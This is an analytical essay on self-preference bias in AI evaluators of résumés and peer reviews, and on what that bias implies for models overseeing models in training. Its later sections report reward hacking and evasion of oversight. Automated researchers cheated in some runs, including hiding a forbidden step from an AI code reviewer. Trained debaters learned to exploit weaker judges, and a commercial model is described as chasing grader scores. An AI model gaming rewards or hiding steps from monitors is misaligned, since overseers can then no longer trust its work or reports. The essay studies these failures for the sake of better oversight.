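Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on models that had preferred their own résumé summaries to the applicants'. In the first, they told the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés, and to focus only on the quality of the content. In the second, the evaluator and two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, each voted for a summary, and the majority decided. They chose small models because these had shown little self-preference.

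The table gives the bias after adjustment for quality, in percentage points. The last column shows the calculated result if the two extra voters tossed coins.

| Evaluator | No remedy | Told to ignore authorship | Voting with two small models | Voting with two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction is free to add, but its effect varied by model. It reduced bias by 49 points for LLaMA-3.3-70B and only 12 for DeepSeek-V3, so an employer would have to test it on its own model. Xu and colleagues meant it to disrupt the evaluator's recognition of its own writing, and they take the results as a sign that this recognition contributes to the bias. But the instruction also told the evaluator to concentrate on content, which could weaken a preference for AI prose even if the evaluator didn't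 recognise the writing as its own. A similar instruction, to ignore grammar and style, failed in the essay-grading experiment by Jadhav and colleagues.

### What coin tosses would achieve

Voting reduced measured bias more than the instruction did for all three models. However, LLaMA-3.2-1B's choices in the original experiment looked close to random, and random votes alone would greatly reduce that measure.

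Suppose both extra voters toss coins. The panel then follows the main evaluator whenever at least one coin agrees with it, which happens three times in four. After adjustment, GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time, so the panel would choose that summary

0.75 × 91% + 0.25 × 9% = 70.5%

of the time, and the applicant's 29.5%. The bias falls from 82 points to 41, although neither new voter has read a word. The same calculation halves the bias of any evaluator.

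The real panels had lower biases than the coins would have produced. This could be because the small models leaned towards the applicants' summaries, by roughly 7 to 16 points each if the three votes were independent. That lean may have been justified, or it may have come from an unrelated bias that happened to offset the main evaluator's. Xu and colleagues reported only each remedy's bias, not its accuracy, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

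Random voters do harm when one candidate is clearly stronger. If an evaluator picks the stronger candidate 96% of the time on its own, a panel of that evaluator and two random voters would do so only 73% of the time. Even with a perfect evaluator, the panel would be right only 75% of the time. An employer who tracked only the bias would think the screening had improved.

An evaluator's bias should therefore be reported with its accuracy. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang and colleagues gave each evaluator 100 pairs of responses whose quality scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of ten. They excluded any evaluator that picked the better response less than 80% of the time. A panel with two members choosing at random would be very unlikely to meet that standard. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) applies the same principle to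 hiring, testing screeners for both accuracy and fairness on cases with a known right answer.

An employer could make test cases from its own files by deleting a required qualification from some résumés and only rewording others. A good evaluator should penalise the deletion and ignore the rewording. *Can AI Judge You?* recommends calibrating screeners in small pilots, which would be a good time to run this test.

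### Using another company's model

If an evaluator favours its own writing, the obvious remedy is to replace it with a model from another developer. This makes the most sense for work with checkable answers. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was far more likely to miss faults in its own programs than in programs by unrelated models.

Switching to an unrelated evaluator would probably do little for people who write prose without AI. In the product comparisons by Laurito and colleagues, it would have removed only about one point of the AI text's nearly 29-point advantage over an even split.

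Changing the evaluator might matter more to applicants who use AI, because evaluators differ in which other models' writing they rate highly. GPT-4o, for example, rated DeepSeek-V3's résumé summaries above its own. A new evaluator may therefore only shift the advantage to a different group of applicants. However, the experiment in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* showed that targeted rewriting is less effective when the evaluator is unfamiliar.

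An employer can also use a panel of models from different developers, but these models still share many mistakes, and the employer has to pay for and test each extra one.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the evaluator compare two responses on one dimension at a time instead of judging which was better overall. The idea comes from research on human judgement, in which people who face a complicated decision fall back on intuition and do better when they break it into parts. The method needs only a new prompt, and it cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would reduce a bias of 20 points to about 14.

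That figure depends on pairs of responses that the researchers treated as equally good because two scoring models had rated them within 0.25 points of each other. But the two models differed by 0.54 points on average on the same response, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonably good given that the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases. The automatic scoring cost $77.81 for 2,000 responses, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

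All the responses came from models, so the 31.5% doesn't show how the method would affect a person who writes unaided. A list of criteria is also not enough by itself, since GPT-5 passed its own faulty programs even though each criterion was a single yes-or-no test. For résumés, separate questions about experience and qualifications should help more than separate questions about clarity and tone, where fluent AI prose can win every comparison.

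### Rewording every submission

An employer could also have a model rewrite every application in one style before the evaluator sees it. If style causes the bias, this should remove much of it. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting two answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. But the rewrite may change the content, as even a grammar edit can, and an applicant who never sees the new version can't correct it.

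Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose a safer version that keeps the original résumé. The employer runs every résumé through its own model, scores both the submitted and rewritten versions, and uses the higher score, so each applicant has two chances, or tickets, to pass.

The researchers began with 50 qualified and 50 unqualified résumés and had eight models improve them. For a product manager job at DoorDash, a delivery company, unqualified résumés improved by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 scored about as well as unedited résumés from qualified people. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 raised scores very little. A second rewrite by the same model also added little. The scheme relies on this, because it means the employer's rewrite gives the most help to applicants who had no good model of their own.

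Suppose an applicant's original résumé would fail. If their own model lifts it over the threshold with probability *a*, and the employer's model does so with probability *h*, then

chance of passing = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

In the invented example below, *h* is 50%.

| | Applicant with a better model | Applicant with a weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted version only | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
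| Two tickets | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The scheme multiplies the gap by 1 − h, so the more often the employer's model succeeds, the smaller the gap becomes.

### The conditions on the guarantee

Unqualified applicants also get a second ticket. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the employer sets a threshold no unqualified applicant can pass, and accepts as many qualified applicants as it can within that constraint. They prove that, under this assumption, two tickets narrow the gap between applicants with better and worse models without lowering the share of qualified applicants who pass in either group.

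The proof also assumes that the employer can keep the same threshold when the scheme starts. That holds if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. A stronger model might lift unqualified résumés over the old threshold. The employer would then have to raise the threshold, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The correction also depends on several other assumptions about résumés and applicants. One is that a rewrite replaces the style completely but leaves skills and experience unchanged, which is false if the rewrite invents a skill. Another is that the better model does at least as well as the weaker one on every résumé. The two groups of applicants must also be equally qualified, and applicants must know which version of their résumé will score higher and send that one. Real applicants usually can't know this, although they can guess that the polished version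 will do better.

Cohen and colleagues extend the scheme to many rounds of rewriting and prove that the advantage of having a better model eventually disappears. This result requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best, but the simple condition for two tickets requires it to be no better, so only an equally good model satisfies both. The threshold must also be set more carefully as rounds are added, because an unqualified résumé with a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50.

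The researchers tested two tickets on 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. They counted applicants as qualified if the job matched their occupation, which is much easier to judge than whether a designer is good or mediocre. The employer and the favoured half of the applicants used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of qualified applicants who passed and the gap in that share between favoured applicants and the rest.

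| Job and model used by the other half | Passed, one ticket | Passed, two tickets | Gap, one ticket | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, no model | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Project manager, no model | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |

The scheme worked very well for designers without AI and barely helped project managers with GPT-3.5. Because the threshold was strict, most qualified applicants failed under either scheme.

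The scorer in this test was Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in the job description. It isn't a language model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of self-preference. If an employer used one model both to rewrite and to evaluate résumés, every applicant would have a version in the style that model prefers, and the preference should matter less. Someone would still need to test that and check that the rewrites add no false claims. Cohen and colleagues told their models to add no facts but inspected only a sample of the rewrites.

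### AI feedback and AI reviews at conferences

Conferences have mostly kept people in charge and used AI to help them. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, which they could use or ignore. According to Baumann and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, though this figure doesn't show how many of the updates were improvements. This design leaves the judgement of the paper with the reviewer.

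AAAI went further in its 2026 pilot and supplied its own AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues built a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. People inspected the early output for 30% of the papers before the system continued.

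The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews had higher average ratings than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising new points (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors (by 0.22). Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

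The survey was voluntary and drew 5,834 responses, a small number for a conference with 22,977 reviewed papers. Everyone knew which review came from the AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps partly because the AI review carried no score and couldn't hurt their paper's chances in the same way. Every paper received an AI review, so AAAI had no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions.

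Blind comparisons keep an evaluator from judging a text by whether it is labeled as AI-written. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' choices are the better evidence, because an AI judge may favor AI writing regardless of its quality.

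Other comparisons have conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

An AI reviewer can write useful comments and still judge a paper badly. In the ICLR data that Baumann and colleagues studied, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, so AAAI's decision to leave scores out of its AI reviews seems sensible. AAAI used AI to find problems, which AI apparently does well, and left people to decide how much those problems mattered.

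### Two experiments without results so far

An experiment that NeurIPS set up for its 2026 conference could show more than a survey. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, to use a model with little guidance, or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in. The conference logs every exchange with the model, so researchers can see how reviewers used it.

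Reviewers in the unassisted group may still use chatbots, as many did under ICML's ban. That would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. In ICML's randomised experiment, Dudík found that permission to use AI barely affected scores and made reviews only 5.5% to 7% longer. The NeurIPS design also measures what area chairs, who may be impressed by polished prose, think of a review, so it can't establish whether the reviewer was right about the paper.

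EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, ran a programme in 2026 that gave authors AI-generated feedback. A related study notice from the University of Texas at Austin, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), describes an anonymous survey that compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews and has no influence on decisions. Neither EMNLP nor NeurIPS seems to have published results by early December 2026.

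Some tools check the reviewers instead. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a pilot of a tool that flags reviews with possible faults. The organisers warn that the tool may flag good reviews and miss poor ones, and treat its flags only as suggestions.

### When a check becomes a policy

Calling a flag a suggestion may not limit its influence. AAAI's AI reviews had no scores or recommendations, yet 13.8% of committee respondents said an AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted a paper. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that any automated check that affects reviewers' attention will also affect what researchers do. She writes in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, that such checks "stop being neutral diagnostics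 and become policy levers".

Hullman distinguishes integrity checks from what she calls epistemic filtering. Integrity checks look for basic faults such as plagiarism, invented references or code that doesn't reproduce the reported numbers, and she has little objection to automating them. She worries about epistemic filtering, which uses software to rank or reject papers based on signs of rigour. Nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so authors will put their effort into whatever the software can detect and neglect what it can't, such as better theory.

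One proposed check reruns a paper's analysis in many reasonable ways and reports how often the result holds. A reviewer might mistake 80% for an 80% chance that the claim is true, but somebody chose which analyses to include, so they aren't a random sample. If the test data had leaked into a model's training data, every rerun could confirm the same false result. A new method that works very well in some settings and badly in others would also fail the check, and Hullman suggests that this might have discouraged early work on language models.

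She thinks human oversight doesn't solve the problem. If the people who built a check can't say what a flag implies about a paper, a busy reviewer is unlikely to know either. Studies of AI-assisted decisions also often find that people rely too much on what the software shows them.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to hold off on AI reviews until the systems resist gaming. Hullman replies that no system will meet that condition, because any signal that helps a paper get accepted becomes a target. She is probably right that no system can resist gaming completely, but some are much easier to game than others. One sentence of praise helped a résumé much more with DeepSeek-V3.2 than with GPT-4o-mini, a difference employers have good reason to care about.

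Hullman asks developers to state what their software detects, which aspect of quality it is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, how it could fail and how authors might adapt. She tried a more formal version of this on a model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether an exact replication had succeeded, helped to judge the effect's strength relative to the noise, but not whether the study had got the effect's direction right.

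## What these settings show about models overseeing models

Companies that build language models also have more text to judge than people can read, so they get many of their scores for a model's answers, programs and plans from other models. Developers often train on these scores, so a mistake can change how a model behaves, whereas one person loses an interview when an employer's evaluator misjudges a résumé.

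### Why developers have models grade models

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems more capable than people. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. It could then be very hard to tell whether the models were doing what their developers wanted.

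The scores matter most in reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a request, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. For a programming problem, the grader can be a simple program that runs tests, but no such program exists for an essay or a research plan.

People can do the grading instead, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that human ratings are expensive and that developers usually collect them separately from training. By the time the ratings arrive, the model may have changed so much that they describe answers it no longer gives. An AI evaluator can grade the current answers immediately and for much less money, though its scores are often less reliable and easier to exploit.

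If a grader rejects a good answer during training, the model misses one reward, but approving a bad answer trains the model to treat flawed work as acceptable.

### From a rewritten résumé to a trained model

Each part of the hiring or peer-review process has a rough counterpart in AI training.

| Hiring, grading and peer review | AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A model's output | A developer can often run it or ask for more |
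| Evaluator | Overseer, the person or model that judges the output | The verdict can become a reward |
| Stylistic rewriting | Optimisation against a flawed reward | Training changes the writer as well as the text |

A flawed reward doesn't fully match what the developer wants. Optimising against it means searching for the highest-scoring answers, including those that score well because of the reward's flaws. Suppose an overseer's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The table shows what happens when training favours the highest-scoring of several answers, measured in standard deviations of quality.

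| Answers to choose from | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Quality improves only half as much as the score suggests, because the overseer has usually overrated the top answer. Systematic errors are worse. If confident wording always earns an extra point, a model in training can learn to use it in every answer, including wrong ones.

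Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that trained models to argue before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the models also learned to exploit the judge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, and he didn't test how OpenAI's training produced this behavior.

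### What carries over

Of the problems seen in these settings, shared mistakes apply most directly to models overseeing models. An overseer will tend to approve errors it would make itself, and training will then reinforce them. When Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 check its own programs, it often missed faults. A developer who used those verdicts as rewards, without running the programs, would teach the model to repeat its bugs. Adding more overseers helps less if they are similar models.

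The findings on shared preferences apply less directly to models overseeing models. In hiring, a general preference for AI writing hurts people who write unaided. In AI training, all the competing answers usually come from models, so favoring AI writing in general doesn't change which answer wins. But answers from one model can still differ in how polished or confident they sound. If the overseer scores those qualities higher, training will produce more of them, and a second overseer with the same preferences won't flag the change.

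The lack of a ground truth is a problem in both settings, though usually a smaller one for AI developers than for employers. Developers keep the rejected answers and can have experts examine some of them, provided the experts can tell which are right.

### What doesn't carry over

Job applicants have aims beyond getting a high score. They have to be able to do the job if they get it, and they may refuse to send a letter full of invented experience, however well it would score. A model in training has no such aims beyond the score, though earlier training may have given it habits, such as a reluctance to make things up, that limit what it will do for a reward.

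The model that writes a résumé also gets no feedback from the screener. If ChatGPT drafts 1,000 cover letters and an employer's evaluator rates 50 of them highly, those ratings aren't used to train ChatGPT. Applicants and authors can adapt by trying several versions, as the rewriting experiments showed, but they stop after a few rounds and the next applicant starts again, whereas reinforcement learning stores what worked in the model itself.

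A model overseeing another model can often check more than a résumé screener can. It can run a program, check a calculation, ask the other model to explain a step, or request the same answer several times and look for contradictions. A screener normally gets one document about events it can't investigate. Many of the biases in hiring come from judging prose when there is little else to judge, and an overseer that can test the work doesn't have to rely on prose.

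### Choosing between research proposals

Some AI developers want models to take over part of AI safety research. The models would then have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out, as employers do with job applicants.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Each model then predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred.

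The final test has 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion would have agreed with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with them 60% of the time.

Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 barely beat chance. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have had about a 40% chance of doing this well. Other results suggest that Fable 5 had some real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, according to the researchers' post about *TASTE*.

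The scores of 60% overall and 69% on those pairs imply that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. The models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more closely, even though their instructions told them not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Essay graders had the same trouble ignoring grammar when told to. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

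The human figure of 77% applies to a selected set of clear cases, labelled by researchers who had discussed them. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question, which is close to chance. In 17% of the disagreements they later analysed, someone had misread the proposal.

A commenter on the post objected that the models had no such chance to discuss. One of the researchers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The selection of proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 graded and filtered the proposals before any person saw them, so it had probably already removed those with the weaknesses that models notice most easily.

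Baig and colleagues found that every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could produce, including models released after it, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Research with a score to aim at

Models have done well at research when they had a good score to aim at. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees).

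Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model, and received a score from a separate evaluation program. It could also see what the others had tried. On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

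share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The evaluation program combined three to five of these shares into a geometric mean by multiplying them and taking the matching root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An automated researcher therefore couldn't get a good score by improving only the easy benchmarks. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden.

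For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the results on the hidden benchmark. But the gains did not carry over when the automated researchers optimised against a single benchmark. A conference should worry about a similar problem if authors can revise their papers against one known AI reviewer, though in this case the developer could detect the problem because it had a hidden test.

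For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it was. The experiment mostly shows how useful cheap trial and error is when the score is reliable. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

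Opus 4.8 was also among the models in TASTE that could not reliably beat chance at reading descriptions of two proposals and picking the one experts preferred, although it did useful research when it could try an idea and measure the result.

Even in this favourable setting, some automated researchers tried to game the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some researchers resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or hid a forbidden step from the automated code review. The code reviewer was also Opus 4.8, so the count could miss any cheating that this model fails to recognise.

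### Arguing before a weaker judge

An overseer that can't check an answer alone might do better if another model points out the answer's flaws. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

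Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which a proposer solves a problem and a critic says whether it agrees. The same strong model played both roles. After each side made its case over two rounds, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

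F1 = 2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + wrong verdicts + missed cases)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that believes everything it reads therefore can't score well. The last column of the table shows how much debate changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy, in hundredths.

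| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

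Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. For training, a drop in wrong approvals is the more valuable kind of improvement.

A strong debater helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read, summarising the objection instead. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate, so a developer could get most of the benefit more cheaply.

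### Why people learned more from debate than models did

Carro and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about AI judges. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy was assigned a true statement and the other a false one, and each defended its statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards.

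The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. After a debate, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92). With consultancy, the share barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

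In tests without induced false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges.

People gained more from the debate, but they started from a much lower level. They were right far less often after it than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had been before it. When a judge is already right 85% of the time, a debate has few errors to correct, and a good argument for the false side can overturn more correct answers. This fits the other study's condition that a critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks.

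The tasks also differed. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input. But when a debater says that Congress restricted supersonic flights in the 1970s, a judge without access to sources can only decide whether the claim sounds plausible. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree with a correct solution, whereas Carro and colleagues always had one debater defend a falsehood. The first study compared debate with consultancy, while the second compared each judge with its own earlier answer. The two results are therefore compatible. Debate seems to help an AI judge when the arguments contain something it can check, and there is much less reason to expect a benefit when they don't.

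### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang and colleagues suspect that debate's adversarial format is part of the problem, because it rewards persuasion. In their alternative, two strong models that disagree look for the exact point on which their answers depend, and either one can adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The models start with one right and one wrong answer, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

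Most of the gain need not come from better judging. Ignoring rare exceptions, the judge accepts whatever the two models agree on, so

judge's accuracy ≈ P(both right) + P(still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the models agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong one a quarter of the time, and otherwise still disagree. A judge that tosses a coin would then be right in 50% + 25% × 0.5 = 62.5% of cases, without understanding anything.

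Having models debate before a judge works if the models are honest and good at recognising a better argument, which the researchers assume. It could fail badly if the models make the same mistakes, because they would sometimes persuade each other of a wrong answer and the judge would accept it.

People also tend to accept what a capable model tells them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Some also read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. The arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Anyone testing an oversight method should therefore check that it is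 more accurate than always agreeing with the model.

### How good a test are hiring and peer review?

These settings are arguably an early test of AI oversight. Applicants and authors have reasons to exploit an evaluator, and they find weaknesses that a laboratory might not look for. Conferences such as ICLR publish thousands of papers with their reviews, which gives outsiders far more evidence than AI developers usually release about their training. Submissions written by people also provide a comparison that is missing when every answer comes from a model. Goel and colleagues drew a lesson for oversight from the finding that evaluators favour models similar to themselves, and this bias is just as relevant to employers.

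The case against applying these results to models overseeing models is that much of what goes wrong in hiring comes from conditions a developer can avoid. The experiments mostly gave a model one short prompt and a document it couldn't check, and many used small or old models. A developer can use a better overseer, give it tools, and plant known errors to see whether it catches them. Some results also concern unfairness to people who write without AI, which has no obvious equivalent when a model grades another model's code.

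The comparison seems most useful for work that is hard to test, such as research proposals or advice about the distant future. An overseer judging such work has little more evidence than a screener reading a résumé, and the TASTE results suggest that current models judge it poorly. For code with good tests, the hiring evidence adds little to what a developer can measure directly.

An evaluator's failures in these settings are also more informative than its successes. If one sentence of praise can move a résumé up four places, a developer has good reason not to use the same model, prompted in the same way, to assign rewards in training. But an evaluator that no applicant has fooled could still fail in training, because the model being trained can make far more attempts than any applicant and keeps what it learns from each one.
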